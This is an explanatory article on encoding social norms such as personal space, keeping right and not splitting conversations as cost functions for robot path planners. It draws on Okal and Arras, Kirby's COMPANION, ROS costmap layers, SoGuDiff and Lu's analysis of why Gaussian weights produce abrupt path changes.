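# Specifying social norms as robot cost functions, and why costs for cultural norms are hard to write by hand

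## How a robot turns social norms into costs

Social robot navigation studies how robots can move among people in ways those people find acceptable. It deals mostly with wheeled service robots that carry luggage, deliver meals or guide visitors in hotels, hospitals, restaurants and airports. These robots have to respect social norms as well as avoid collisions. *From Learning to Relearning* (2021), a paper on bias in robot navigation, defines social norms as standards of conduct based on widely shared beliefs about how people should behave in a given situation. Its examples include staying out of people's personal space, not blocking their way and approaching them from the front. Designers usually build such norms into the robot's software as costs, which are numbers set higher for rude paths than for polite ones.

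A luggage robot at the entrance of a hotel lobby has to reach the lifts on the far side. Guests are queuing at the reception desk, and two people are talking in the middle of the floor, a metre and a half apart. The robot is half a metre wide, so it can drive straight to the lifts between the two people without touching anyone. This is the shortest path without a collision, but a person who took it would be expected to apologise for walking through the conversation.

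Eirale, Leonetti and Chiaberge (2024), in *Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning*, simulated a robot whose goal lay at the front of a queue, with groups of people chatting along the way. With ordinary obstacle costs alone, the planned path ran between people in conversation and then straight to the head of the line, because those costs did not account for queues or conversations. Better prediction of people's movements would not have helped much, since the people in the queue and in the groups were standing still.

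### Planners, costmaps, features and weights

The program that searches for a path is the planner. In Nav2, an open-source navigation package for mobile robots, the planner's task is to compute a path that fulfils some objective function, for example to reach a goal by the shortest route. For a robot among people, the objective is a cost function: a rule that gives every possible path a number. The planner returns the path with the lowest number. (Researchers who come from machine learning often write a reward function instead, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.)

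The planner searches a simplified map of the floor, commonly a costmap. Nav2's *Environmental Representation* describes it as a regular two-dimensional grid in which each cell holds a cost. Several layers write into this grid. One can hold the walls from a stored map, another the obstacles that the robot's sensors currently detect, and a developer can add a layer that changes the costs according to any rule. In EasyNav, a similar package, a cell holds a number from 0 to 255. Free floor is 0, an obstacle is 254 and unknown space is 255, while the values from 1 to 252 represent gradually increasing difficulty. A social norm can use this middle range to give the spot right beside a guest a higher cost than open floor without marking it as an obstacle.

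Eirale and colleagues define a path as a chain of neighbouring cells and its cost as the sum of the costs of its steps. The cost of a step is the distance to the next cell, plus that cell's value in a global costmap of walls and fixed furniture, plus its value in a local costmap of whatever the sensors currently detect. To make the robot polite, they add the cell's value in a social costmap, which a neural network generates from the positions of the people and the goal. Around a queue, the network places a U-shaped barrier that is open only behind the last person. In a conversation, it fills the space between the speakers with a virtual obstacle.

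The search algorithm can stay the same. A standard algorithm such as A* keeps a list of partial paths and always extends the one with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, the algorithm returns the lowest-cost path on the grid. In the simulated scene, adding the extra layer was enough to send the robot around the groups and to the back of the queue.

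Two more terms complete the vocabulary. A feature is a measurable property of a path or a place, such as the length of the path or the distance to the nearest person. A weight is the number that says how much a feature counts. The standard form of a social cost function multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

cost(path) = w₁ · f₁(path) + w₂ · f₂(path) + … + wₙ · fₙ(path)

Here f₁ to fₙ are the features and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. *VLM-Social-Nav* (2024) describes a navigation system that scores the robot's possible motions using a cost function with three terms, each with a non-negative weight. One term encourages movement towards the goal, one discourages collisions and one covers social norms. The social term can itself be a weighted sum. Sato and Law (2026), in *Socially Consistent Multi-Robot Navigation Using Decoupled Planning and Trajectory Coordination*, build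 theirs from three parts. The first grows with the robot's distance from the wall on its right, to keep the robot to the right. The second penalises changes in that distance, to stop it weaving. The third applies in wide areas and penalises closeness to the left wall, to leave room for oncoming traffic. Which wall is on the right depends on the direction of travel, so they attach the cost to the step from one cell to the next rather than to the cell alone.

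When the cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its steps, the planner can compare two unfinished paths without knowing how either will end. If a designer can express a norm step by step, it can therefore be added to existing software with almost no extra effort.

### Two paths through the lobby

Suppose the planner in the lobby has two candidate paths. One goes between the two talkers. The other is longer because it goes around them, and it also runs along the tail of the queue. The designer has chosen three features. The weights in the table are invented.

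| Feature | Weight | Path through the pair | Path around the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length in metres | 1 | 12 | 17 |
| Metres driven within 1.2 m of a person | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Conversations crossed | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total cost | | 19 | 21 |

The path through the pair costs 12 + 2 + 5 = 19 and the path around them costs 17 + 4 + 0 = 21, so the robot interrupts the conversation. Raising only the weight on crossed conversations, from 5 to 10, increases the cost of the path through the pair to 24. The path around them still costs 21, so the robot takes the detour.

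The choice flips at a weight of exactly 7. Each metre of driving adds 1 to the total, so the weight on a crossed conversation is the number of extra metres the hotel will accept to avoid one interruption. Weights are exchange rates between features, so only their ratios matter. Doubling all three weights doubles both totals, but the robot drives the same path.

The weights also can't be judged separately. Suppose a designer keeps the weight of 10 for crossed conversations but raises the weight on closeness from 1 to 3 to make the robot more considerate. The path through the pair now costs 12 + 6 + 10 = 28, and the path around them costs 17 + 12 + 0 = 29. The robot goes between the talkers again because the detour passes close to the queue, which the higher closeness weight penalizes more.

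### Okal and Arras on norms and tests

In 2016 the roboticists Billy Okal and Kai Arras proposed a common formal language for such robots. Until then, research groups had used their own metrics and their own understanding of what a norm is, which made their methods hard to compare.

Okal and Arras start with the environment, which is the space and all the entities in it, such as people, desks and walls. Every entity has a pose, which for a person includes position and velocity, and a set of attributes, such as age or whether the person is carrying luggage. Some pairs of entities also have relations, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Two guests who are probably together might get a group relation with strength 0.7. In the lobby, the designer would want one relation between the two talkers and others linking each guest in the queue to the next.

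In their definition, a norm is a property of the robot's environment, percepts and actions, together with a set of tests for adherence. A norm test is a function that takes the environment, the percepts and a trajectory and returns 1 if the trajectory adheres to the norm and 0 otherwise. The robot's behaviour is normative if and only if every test of every norm returns 1. A path that respects everyone's personal space but cuts through one conversation therefore fails, just as a path that fails every test does.

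Applying norms therefore depends heavily on what the robot can perceive. Okal and Arras even argue that normative and non-normative behaviour differ only in which perceived aspects of the environment influence the decision. If the robot's software cannot detect that two people are together, it cannot apply a norm about conversations.

One of their examples is a norm on personal space, which says that the robot should always minimise intrusions. Its distances come from proxemics, the study of the space that people keep around themselves, which puts the personal zone at 0.45 to 1.2 metres and the social zone at 1.2 to 3.6 metres. The robot passes the test if the amount of intrusion stays at or below a threshold. Turning a matter of degree ("minimise") into a yes-or-no test means that somebody has to choose this threshold, which the designer can find by experiment.

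The norm on interaction spaces, which tells the robot not to cross through a group, has a stranger formula. As printed, it adds up the robot's distances to the interaction areas and requires the sum to stay below a threshold. Read literally, this reverses a norm that is easy to understand in words, because it favours a path close to the conversation over one that stays well away. Presumably the formula should measure disturbance instead.

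Okal and Arras separate the norm tests from task measures such as path length or time to the goal, so that a designer can see how much efficiency the robot loses by following norms. Following a norm doesn't always reduce overall efficiency. For example, falling in behind someone who is heading the same way through a dense crowd may lengthen the robot's path, but the robot gets stuck less often.

### Their argument about designing costs by hand

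To find a path rather than only test one, Okal and Arras use cost functions. The most common way to generate normative behaviour, they write, is to formulate a cost function that encodes it and have the planner search with that function. They argue that designing such a function by hand is often very difficult, especially because the specification of the behaviour is inherently ambiguous, as it depends on social and cultural aspects of the people involved. A common simplification is to model the cost function as a weighted mixture of basic features of the environment and the entities in it. In their formalism, these features can come straight from the poses, attributes and relations, which makes them easier to devise, but the weights still have to be found.

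Okal and Arras say that these costs are "often" hard to write by hand, and they name ambiguity as the main reason but not the only one. They did not measure the difficulty. Their case study compares a cost function learned from human driving with plain obstacle avoidance and includes no hand-written social cost, so their claim about manual design rests on reasoning and on experience in the field. *Motion Planning and Control for Mobile Robot Navigation Using Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, also calls cost definitions for navigation among other agents "usually elusive" and gives differing social norms as an example of why.

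Minimizing a weighted sum of costs also doesn't guarantee normative behaviour as defined. The definition requires the behaviour to pass every test, but in a weighted sum a shorter route can offset the cost of passing between people in conversation, so the lowest-cost path may still fail a test. Ranking the norms is one attempt to fix this.

### Three difficulties in one argument

Ambiguity, culture and mixing ratios are better treated separately, although they appear in the argument as parts of one problem. What helps with one may do nothing for the others. A designer can struggle to set the mixing ratios, or weights, even for a norm that everybody agrees on. Norms can also differ from place to place, and even people who live with a norm can be unsure what it requires.

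If every guest in the lobby agrees that a robot should not drive between people who are talking, the designer knows that the weight on crossed conversations should be above zero. She still does not know whether 5 is enough, and in the example it was too low. Working software contains many numbers like this. In the source code of Nav2, one part of the program that scores the robot's possible motions gives the costmap a default weight of 3.81, which is hard to interpret without having watched the robot drive with it.

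One remedy is to search for the weights using recorded data. *G2-Nav* (2026) builds its costmap with a vision-language model (a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text), but it still has three costmap weights to set. The paper sets them by grid search, which tries combinations from a fixed list, on the longest trial in SCAND, a dataset of 138 recorded trials in which human experts demonstrate how a robot should drive among people. It then uses the same values for the rest of the evaluation, including live runs on a crowded campus. One recording is weak evidence about manners in general, but this is a workable way to set weights. The need for the search doesn't come from cultural differences, because a designer would still have to find the weights if everyone had the same manners.

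Weights may be the wrong tool for handling differences in social norms between places. Sato and Law state that their three social terms follow convention in the United States, and that they tune the weights for different environments and social conventions. But the weights cannot be negative, so tuning the keep-right term cannot make a robot keep left. A high weight keeps the robot close to the right-hand wall, a low one weakens this effect, and zero removes it. For a building where people pass on the left, the designer has to replace the term, which their method allows because the planner can use any other social cost that does not depend on sensing people. The designer then needs to know the local custom, and may easily overlook that a custom is local. *From Learning to Relearning*, for example, lists passing on the right among the social norms for navigation without naming a country.

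Once the designer has that knowledge, the norm itself can be unambiguous, since "keep left" is as clear an instruction as "keep right". But Okal and Arras tie the ambiguity to the people involved rather than the place, which makes their point harder to dismiss, because a hotel lobby may hold guests from a dozen countries at once. Schaible, Ji and colleagues (2026) add in *SoGuDiff* that conventions also vary with context and deployment requirements, but many existing systems learn a single behaviour that can't be adjusted while the robot is running.

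With the remaining norms, it is unclear what a robot should do in a given situation. DARPA's *Teaching Robots "Manners"* (2017) reports on a project that the American defence research agency funded to put human norms into a form that machines can use. Reza Ghanadan, the programme manager, described norms as enormous in number, highly specific to context, sometimes in conflict and continuously changing. All of this can be true within a single building. Robots add a further complication because people have had little time to form expectations about them. According to *Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences* (2023), what counts as socially appropriate depends on culture, people's attitudes to robots, and the robot's appearance and task. The paper uses SocNavBench, a simulator that replays the paths of real pedestrians as a robot moves among them. The simulator reports many measures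 of the robot's movement, such as path length and distance from pedestrians, but there is no definition of "best".

The lobby also has cases like this. Two guests of the same hotel, from the same town, could disagree about whether a robot that only needs to get past a queue blocking the way to the lifts must go round the end or may slip through a gap, as a waiter with a tray would. They could also disagree about whether two people standing together looking at their phones count as a conversation. A grid search over the weights cannot resolve these disagreements, because it needs examples of correct behaviour to compare against, and people disagree about which examples are correct.

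## The case for writing the costs by hand

A designer who writes a cost by hand has to take a side in such disagreements, and her colleagues can see which side she took. If she decides that two guests looking at their phones don't count as a conversation, that decision is a line of code that anyone who disagrees can find and change. The lobby robot's mistake was just as easy to trace. The weight on crossed conversations was too low, and raising it fixed the problem. Nobody had to record people walking or driving first, or change the planner.

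### Kirby's conventions as costs

The roboticist Rachel Kirby developed this approach at Carnegie Mellon University in a framework called COMPANION, short for Constraint-Optimizing Method for Person-Acceptable Navigation. Kirby, Simmons and Forlizzi introduced it in *COMPANION* (2009), and Kirby extended it in her doctoral thesis, *Social Robot Navigation* (2010). Two of the framework's costs cover path length and obstacles, which matter to any robot. The others represent social conventions, such as respecting personal space and tending to the right. Designers can add as many conventions as they like. In *Contextualized Robot Navigation* (2014), a thesis on adapting robots' paths to their surroundings, Lu notes that Kirby modelled both personal space and passing on the right with Gaussians, which are bell-shaped functions that peak at one point and fall off smoothly around it.

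Kirby and colleagues apply these costs in the global planner, which plans the whole route to the goal, so the robot can move to the right side of a hallway well before it meets anyone. If only the software that avoids nearby obstacles applied the convention, the robot would have to swerve at the last moment.

The social costs are soft, despite the word "constraint" in the name. Lu quotes Kirby's reason: "Human social conventions are tendencies, rather than strict rules". This is a good answer to the objection that the lowest-cost path may fail one of Okal and Arras's norm tests. In a hallway 1.5 metres wide, a robot cannot pass anyone without coming closer than 1.2 metres. If personal space were a strict rule, the robot would have to wait until the hallway was empty. With a cost, it keeps as far to the side as it can and passes, as a person would.

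Kirby tested the framework in simulation in many different scenarios, and showed that the robot's behaviour changes when the designer changes the costs' relative weights or swaps in conventions from another culture. She also ran a study in which people passed a real robot, Grace, in a hallway. They interpreted its behaviour according to human social norms and ascribed different personalities to it depending on how socially it behaved. She then extended the costs to a robot that escorts a person side by side. In simulation, it sped up or slowed down to stay alongside its companion round corners, and returned to the person's side after a narrow passage.

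The simulations show that the written conventions produce the intended movement, but not that people like it. That makes the hallway study more important, although it covers only one kind of encounter. *Modeling human-like robot personalities* (2021) supports it with a similar experiment, in which 20 people each walked past an oncoming robot several times. Between passes, the experimenters changed only the robot's settings for distance and speed, to give it an "extrovert" or an "introvert" personality or no social behaviour at all. Of the 20 participants, 19 noticed a difference in personality, so changing a few readable numbers was enough to change how the robot came across.

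Researchers have written less about how to choose those numbers. Lu reviewed Kirby's costs and those of several other groups, and found little to no discussion of how the researchers had arrived at parameters that worked.

### The shape of personal space

Many other researchers have used Kirby's personal-space cost. *Beyond the Plane* (2025) extends it to three dimensions, and *Socially-aware Object Transportation by a Mobile Manipulator in Static Planar Environments* (2025) applies it to a robot that carries objects, accounting for the positions of the arm and the object as well as the base.

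The simplest version is a circular Gaussian around the person:

cost(d) = exp(−d² / 2v)

Here d is the distance to the person in metres and v is the variance, which sets how far the cost extends. With v = 0.5, the cost is 1 at the person's position, 0.37 at one metre and 0.02 at two metres. The designer multiplies this cost by a weight and adds the result to the costmap.

Kirby's version reaches further in front of a person than behind. Barnaud, Morgado and colleagues (2014), in *Proxemics models for human-aware navigation in robotics*, write it as two Gaussians that meet along the line of the person's shoulders. Scaled so that it peaks at 1, the cost is:

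cost(a, b) = exp(−a² / 2v₁ − b² / 2v₂)

Here a is the distance ahead of or behind the person, and b is the distance to the side. The side variance v₂ is the same everywhere, while v₁ has one value in front of the person and a smaller one behind. On the shoulder line a is zero, so the cost does not jump where the two halves meet. One of their examples uses variances of 1.0 for the front, 0.5 for the sides and 0.3 for the rear. A metre from the person, the cost is 0.61 in front, 0.37 to the side and 0.19 behind.

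The designer stretches the front half to model someone who is walking. Doubling the front variance from 1.0 to 2.0 raises the cost two metres ahead of the person from 0.14 to 0.37 and leaves the cost beside and behind her unchanged. If the front variance grows with walking speed, the robot leaves more room ahead of people who walk faster.

This cost can discourage a robot from passing between two people who are talking, even though it has no term for conversations. The two talkers in the lobby face each other, a metre and a half apart. Barnaud and colleagues treat each person's cost as the probability of disturbing that person. To combine the costs, they multiply the probabilities of not disturbing each person and subtract the product from 1. At the midpoint between the talkers, each cost is 0.75, so the combined cost is 1 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.94. At a point 0.75 metres behind one of them, the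 nearer person's cost is 0.39 and the other's is 0.08, so the combined cost is 0.44. The combined cost is higher between them because the front halves of their personal spaces overlap there.

Barnaud and colleagues tested this idea against a classic experiment by the psychologists Efran and Cheyne, who had two assistants stand 0.61 to 1.37 metres apart in a narrow corridor and pretend to talk. Across three corridors, 1,256 unsuspecting passers-by either walked between the two or squeezed past behind one of them. The further apart the pair stood, the more people walked between them. Barnaud and colleagues simulated a robot in all 43 combinations of corridor and distance. They tried 8,091 candidate costs, which used personal spaces, an extra cost for the space between the talkers, or both. With the best settings, personal spaces alone closely matched the human choices, provided the spaces were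 longer in front.

The researchers chose the best settings using the same 43 situations in which they measured the match, so the match doesn't show that those settings would predict behaviour elsewhere. Other settings of the same formula fitted badly. But the study shows that researchers can check a handwritten cost against data from psychology and reject it if it fails. This cost also makes perception easier, because the robot needs to know where people stand and which way they face, but doesn't have to work out who is talking to whom.

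A short formula is also easy to correct. *Efficient and Robust Pedestrian Detection using Deep Learning for Human-Aware Navigation* (2016) keeps the asymmetric shape for people who are walking, but uses a circular Gaussian for people who are standing, because the asymmetric shape may let the robot pass too close behind them. It uses a different cost for handing over an object, since the robot has to come within arm's length, and adds a term that makes the robot overtake walkers on the left. *Evaluating Directional Cost Models in Navigation* (Kruse, Kirsch and colleagues, 2014) notes that when people move unpredictably, a robot that keeps planning new routes around their personal spaces can look confused. Kruse and colleagues therefore used a directional cost, which makes the robot adjust its speed instead of its path where possible, and tried it with participants and a PR2, a wheeled research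 robot. In both cases the designers could trace the problem to a property of the formula and change that property.

Designers do not always use this freedom. *SAP-CoPE* (2025), which plans paths for an indoor mobility system, makes the front of the personal space twice as large as the other sides and gives the whole field one weight. It acknowledges that the size should depend on factors such as a person's age and gender, but uses the same size for everyone. A better rule would be easy to write once somebody knew what it should be, but the robot would also have to recognise the people it applies to.

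### Social layers in the Robot Operating System

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is an open-source platform that many robots share. When Lu wrote in 2014, its navigation software ran on dozens of robots, most of them on wheels, though some walked or flew. The software's costmap could already represent social norms, because it used the values between free floor and obstacle to discourage the robot from driving close to walls. These costs fell exponentially with distance from the obstacle.

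Every cost was stored in a single grid, which made the costs hard to update separately. Suppose a cell near a wall has a cost of 40 because of the wall and another 30 because a guest is standing nearby. The grid stores only the total of 70, so when the guest leaves, the software has no record of how much to subtract. The same lack of information causes trouble when the sensors report open floor in a cell that the grid marks as an obstacle. The software should clear the cell if the obstacle was a person who has since walked away, but not if it was a glass wall that the sensors can't detect, because the robot would then collide with it.

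Lu solved this by giving every source of costs its own layer. The software updates the master grid in two passes. It first goes through the layers in order and draws a box around all the cells that any of them needs to change. Then each layer in turn writes its costs into the part of the grid inside that box. A layer can keep its own copy of its data, so the software can recalculate the guest's cost without losing the wall's.

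Layers let the designer give each norm its own module. She can display the personal-space layer by itself, switch it off to see its effect, or replace a keep-right layer with a keep-left one, without changing the walls or the planner. Nav2, the package described earlier, also uses layers. The costs in a layer do not have to be written by hand, though. Eirale and colleagues also add their social costmap as an extra layer, but a neural network fills it in. A separate layer also does not guarantee a sensible path. Lu found that small changes to a Gaussian's parameters can send the robot somewhere its designer did not expect.

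### One scale instead of free weights

Hand-written costs remain in use in 2026, sometimes to produce training examples for neural networks. SoGuDiff, a system Schaible and colleagues published in September 2026, plans paths with a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a path remains. The network learns by imitating examples from a program that generates many candidate paths for each scene and keeps several that score low on a hand-written cost function.

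Schaible and colleagues took the social terms in the cost function from documented conventions. The robot should keep clear of people's space, pass on the agreed side and give way to people coming towards it. It should not come up directly behind people, cut in front of them or split groups. Two more terms reward smooth movement and progress towards the goal.

The user has four settings between −1 and +1, for distance, passing side, yielding and deference to groups, instead of a free weight for each social term. For the spatial terms, a setting changes the radius of the zone that the robot keeps around people. The radius is scaled between the outer limits of three proxemic zones described by the anthropologist Edward Hall: about 0.5 metres (intimate), 1.2 (personal) and 3.7 (social). The scale between them is logarithmic, so the halfway point between 1.2 and 3.7 metres is 2.1. At −1 the zone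 shrinks to 0.5 metres, and every path without a collision stays outside it anyway, because the robot and the pedestrians each have a radius of 0.25 metres in the simulation. For the terms about time, such as giving way, the program divides the distance by a typical walking speed of 1.34 metres per second, so the robot looks 2.8 seconds ahead with a radius of 3.7 metres and 0.4 seconds ahead with one of 0.5 metres.

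A hotel manager who has never seen the code can have an opinion on whether a robot should keep 1.2 metres from guests, but not on whether a weight should be 3.81. SoGuDiff's passing-side setting also removes a limitation of Sato and Law's cost, whose non-negative weights could never turn keeping right into keeping left. The sign of the setting selects the side, and its size determines how strictly the robot keeps to it.

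Schaible and colleagues tested each setting in 500 simulated scenes with corridors, crossings, head-on encounters and groups:

| Setting | What they measured | At −1 | At +1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | Mean distance to the nearest person | 2.27 m | 3.28 m |
| Passing side | Side on which the robot passes people (−1 always left, +1 always right) | −0.71 | +0.76 |
| Yielding | Share of time less than 1.5 seconds from contact | 1.03% | 0.19% |
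| Deference to groups | Share of time between two people walking together | 20.0% | 7.5% |

In another 500 scenes, with random crowds and all settings at zero, the robot reached its goal 99% of the time. It was faster on average than all ten planners it was compared with, although several of them entered people's personal space less often. Changing the distance setting gave SoGuDiff a range of trade-offs between speed and distance from people, and this range was better than what any of the ten planners achieved.

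The settings are not independent. At +1, the distance setting reduced the time the robot spent between companions to zero, which the group setting did not do. This fits the result of Barnaud and colleagues, since a wide enough personal space around two people closes the gap between them. But at that setting the robot ran out of time in 5% of the scenes.

Schaible and colleagues also ran the hand-written cost directly, without the neural network. With deference to groups set to +1, the robot followed the norm more closely than it did with the trained network, spending only 1% of its time between companions instead of 7.5%. But it failed to reach its goal in time in 26% of the scenes, whereas with the network it always arrived. These differences show that imitating a written cost does not reproduce it exactly.

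None of these numbers comes from people's judgements. The simulated pedestrians did not react to the robot, and the measurements use some of the same distances as the cost, so the numbers show only that each setting changes what it should. The result is polite only if the conventions and distances were right. The total cost is still a weighted sum, so somebody has to decide how much the social terms count against progress towards the goal.

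### How closely ordinary planners match human drivers

If ordinary planners already drive much as people do, a designer has less to write. Raj and colleagues tested this in 2024 on SCAND, a set of recordings of human experts driving robots around a university campus. At each moment in a recording, they gave a planner a goal ten metres further along the human driver's path and compared the planned path with the driven one. They measured the difference by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other.

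Raj and colleagues compared four planners at their default settings. One was the standard ROS planner, which treats people like any other obstacle. Another added a social layer to it that puts a Gaussian around each person, and the other two had more elaborate costs for human comfort and safety. All four performed similarly, but the standard planner did best, staying within a metre of the human path in about 80% of cases. In roughly 5% of cases, the planners strayed by more than three metres. The researchers inspected 50 of these cases and found that they often required an understanding of the situation that such planners lack.

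This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep an existing planner and write costs only for the cases it gets wrong. It is less encouraging for the social costs themselves, since at their default settings they brought the paths no closer to the human ones. (Nobody had tuned them for that campus.)

The same study contains the best evidence for doing without training data. Raj and colleagues trained a neural network to copy the human drivers. The network beat the standard planner on SCAND scenes it had not seen in training, but it did much worse on new encounters they staged in a laboratory, where the planner did as well as before. They suggested combining the two, with the learned model taking over where the planner is likely to fail. They also reported that, to their knowledge, most service robots in use still run on conventional planners, because engineers can test and debug these planners.

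*ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a larger and more varied dataset, with more than 29 hours of recordings of human-driven robots from eight sites in five countries. It set the goals five metres ahead instead of ten and used a different program for local planning. The distances between planned and driven paths were similar to those on SCAND, but the planner failed twice as often per minute and four times as often per five metres of driving.

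The main cause of failure was a person standing on the goal point. The human driver presumably reached that point a few seconds later, after the person had moved, while the planner had to find a path there immediately. Such failures reflect how crowded the scenes were more than how poorly the planner followed social norms. If Marpally and colleagues could measure a distance only where the planner produced a path, the comparison that found similar distances leaves out the hardest scenes.

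Even a close match is weak evidence of good manners. The measure ignores time, so a robot that waits for someone to pass gets the same score as one that drives straight at her, if both follow the same line. The one-metre margin is also wide for indoor spaces. In a hallway 1.5 metres wide, the centre of a robot half a metre wide can move sideways by at most a metre, so the robot matches the human driver even if they keep to opposite sides.

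The human path is not a fixed standard either. *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (2025) disregards comparisons with manually driven robots because the result depends on the operator's skill. Two skilled operators can also make different choices. In the lobby, one might steer the robot behind the left-hand talker and the other behind the right-hand one. If each leaves 0.75 metres of clearance, their paths are three metres apart. The path between the talkers is 1.5 metres from each of these, so by this measure the robot that interrupts the conversation matches each operator more closely than the other operator does.

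## Why hand-set weights give unexpected paths

When the lobby robot drove between the two talkers, its designer could fix the mistake by raising one weight. The Gaussian cost for personal space is harder to adjust. A designer who raises it gradually may see no change for a long time, and then see the path jump by several metres. In a narrow hallway, a larger personal space can even make the robot drive straight at the person. These problems can occur even when the designer knows exactly how much room a guest wants.

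Lu ran into this problem while preparing an experiment for his thesis. He wanted a robot to move to one side of a hallway as early as possible when someone came the other way. He put a Gaussian cost around the person, as Kirby had done. Small changes to its settings gave unpredictable paths, and he could not get the behaviour he wanted. He then worked out which path a planner chooses around a single Gaussian, and why.

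### The price of a detour

Lu's model has one person on the straight line between the robot and its goal, a long way from both. The robot moves over a grid one cell at a time, never diagonally. The cost of each step is a constant P plus the cell's personal-space cost, A · exp(−d² / 2s²), where d is the distance to the person in cells, A is the height of the Gaussian and s is its width (standard deviation). P keeps the path short. Without it, the best path would lead as far from the person as possible. So P is the weight on path length, and A is the weight on personal space.

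On this grid, the best path is always shaped like a square bracket. The robot moves y cells to the side, drives past the person in a straight line, and moves y cells back. Other direct paths that go equally far to the side are just as long, but they keep the robot near the person for more time. The planner therefore only has to choose y, where y = 0 means driving straight ahead.

Moving out and back adds 2y steps, which cost 2Py. In return, the robot passes the person where the personal-space cost is lower. Adding up the Gaussian along the whole line gives about A · s · √(2π) for a path through the person's position, and exp(−y² / 2s²) times as much for a path at distance y. Compared with driving straight, a detour therefore costs:

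extra cost(y) = 2Py + A · s · √(2π) · (exp(−y² / 2s²) − 1)

The second term is the saving, so it is negative. The detour is cheaper if the total is below zero.

Moving one cell further out adds 2P to the cost and saves about A · √(2π) · (y/s) · exp(−y² / 2s²). At the best distance these two amounts are equal, which gives:

P/A = √(π/2) · (y/s) · exp(−y² / 2s²)

The right-hand side is zero at y = 0, rises to about 0.76 at y = s, and falls back towards zero. If P/A is above 0.76, the equation has no solution. Every further cell of detour adds more cost than it removes, so the robot drives straight ahead. If P/A is lower, there are two solutions. The farther one is the best detour. The nearer one is a local maximum of the total cost, because a Gaussian is almost flat at the top and a small sidestep removes very little cost.

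### Why the path jumps

Lu found numerically that the best detour has a lower cost than no detour only when P/A is below about 0.566.

In his example, the Gaussian has a height of 98 and a width of 100 cells. At P = 55, the ratio is 0.561, and the best path passes about 159 cells from the person and costs about 135 less than driving straight. At P = 56, the ratio is 0.571, and the best detour, which passes about 157 cells from the person, costs about 180 more than driving straight, so the planned path runs through the person's position. No value of P produces a path in between. With 5-centimetre cells, increasing one weight by less than 2% moves the path by about eight metres.

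The distance is so large because the Gaussian is unusually wide, but the path changes abruptly at any width. Just below the threshold, the robot passes at a distance of about 1.6 times the Gaussian's width, and just above it, the robot makes no detour. To get a passing distance between these two, a designer has to narrow the Gaussian as well as change the weights. Lu concluded that tuning a single parameter cannot produce the full range of passing distances.

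His model leaves out the person's body. A real planner treats the body as an obstacle, so the robot heads straight for the person and swerves only enough to avoid a collision.

The threshold also explains why a designer may adjust a social cost for a long time without seeing the path change. The navigation software in ROS had a default P of 50, which Lu did not know at first. By his formula, the robot then stays on the straight path for any height below about 88. The threshold also depends on the planner. When Lu's simulated robot could move diagonally, which makes detours shorter, the ratio at which detours disappeared rose from 0.57 to about 1.4. At P = 50, a height of 40 would therefore produce a detour with diagonal moves but not without them. Replacing the planner can change how a robot moves around people even if the social costs stay the same.

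Lu also planned paths around a live person, using sensor data from a PR2. Raising the height first moved the path further away, but at the highest setting the path came back as close to the person as possible. The formula doesn't predict this return, but it assumes that the robot starts far outside the personal space, where moving sideways costs only P per step. Presumably the Gaussian in this test was wide enough to reach the robot's starting point, so raising the height also raised the cost of the sidestep.

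### A wider personal space in a corridor

Walls make the problem worse because they limit how far the robot can move aside. The following example uses Lu's formula but not his numbers. A robot half a metre wide drives down a hotel corridor 1.5 metres wide, and a guest stands in the middle. The cells measure 5 centimetres, so the robot's centre can move at most 10 cells to either side. P is 50 and A is 98.

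The designer starts with a personal-space width of 8 cells, or 40 centimetres. Moving to the wall and back adds 20 steps, which add 1,000 to the total cost, but it lowers the personal-space cost by about 1,065. The path along the wall therefore has a total cost about 65 lower than the straight path. Then a guest complains that the robot comes too close, and the designer doubles the width to 16 cells. The extra steps still add 1,000, but the detour now lowers the personal-space cost by only about 697, so the straight path's total cost is about 303 lower.

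| Width of the Gaussian | Passing distance on open floor | Path along the wall, compared with straight ahead | Choice in the corridor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 cells (40 cm) | 0.67 m | 65 cheaper | Along the wall |
| 16 cells (80 cm) | 1.35 m | 303 dearer | Straight at the guest |

Widening the Gaussian raises the cost beside the wall from 46% to 82% of the cost at the guest's position, so the robot now gains little by moving over. If the designer tests the new width in the lobby, the passing distance doubles as she hoped, and the mistake shows only when the robot enters the corridor. She could correct it by raising the Gaussian's height above about 141, but nothing about a wider personal space suggests that the height must change too.

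Lu saw this pattern when he planned paths in a hallway with ROS. At first, larger settings made the robot stay near the wall for longer, but when he raised them further, the path went back to the shortest route.

### A cost for hallways, and a test with people

For his experiment, Lu replaced the Gaussian with a cost written for hallways. If the person is on the left, the cost falls linearly from 140 on the left side of the hallway to 20 on the right, and it does so along the hallway's whole length.

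A rough calculation shows why this works better. In a hallway 1.5 metres wide, with 5-centimetre cells, the cost falls by 4 with every cell away from the person. From the middle of the hallway, moving one cell away from the person adds two steps, which cost at most 260 in total if P is 50. The robot then saves 4 on every cell it drives along the hallway, which offsets the added cost within 65 cells, or 3.25 metres. The slope is constant, so the same is true of each further cell, and the robot moves all the way to the side. Lu reported that this cost needed little tuning. It is less general than a Gaussian, but he argued that people also take cues from the building they are in.

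Lu tested the linear cost with 30 people, who carried boxes along a 17-metre hallway while a robot drove towards them on some of the trips. The robot used either the standard navigation or the linear cost. For about half the participants in each group, it also turned its head towards them at intervals. Lu expected people to walk faster past a robot that moved aside early, because they would know where it was going. They were slightly faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). The head movements made no significant difference either, and nor were there significant differences in the questionnaire answers. The clearest result was that people walked faster when the robot was parked.

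Lu estimated the study's statistical power at about 0.2, so an experiment of this size would detect a difference like the one he saw only about one time in five. The null result is therefore weak evidence against the linear cost. The robot did move aside earlier, as the norm requires, but it is still unclear whether this helps the people in the hallway.

### How experts misjudge rewards

The planner compares costs summed over whole paths, so a higher or wider hill around a guest on the costmap may not keep the robot further away. A designer who looks at the costmap sees the hill and naturally expects that it will. Experts in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time, also tend to overlook such sums.

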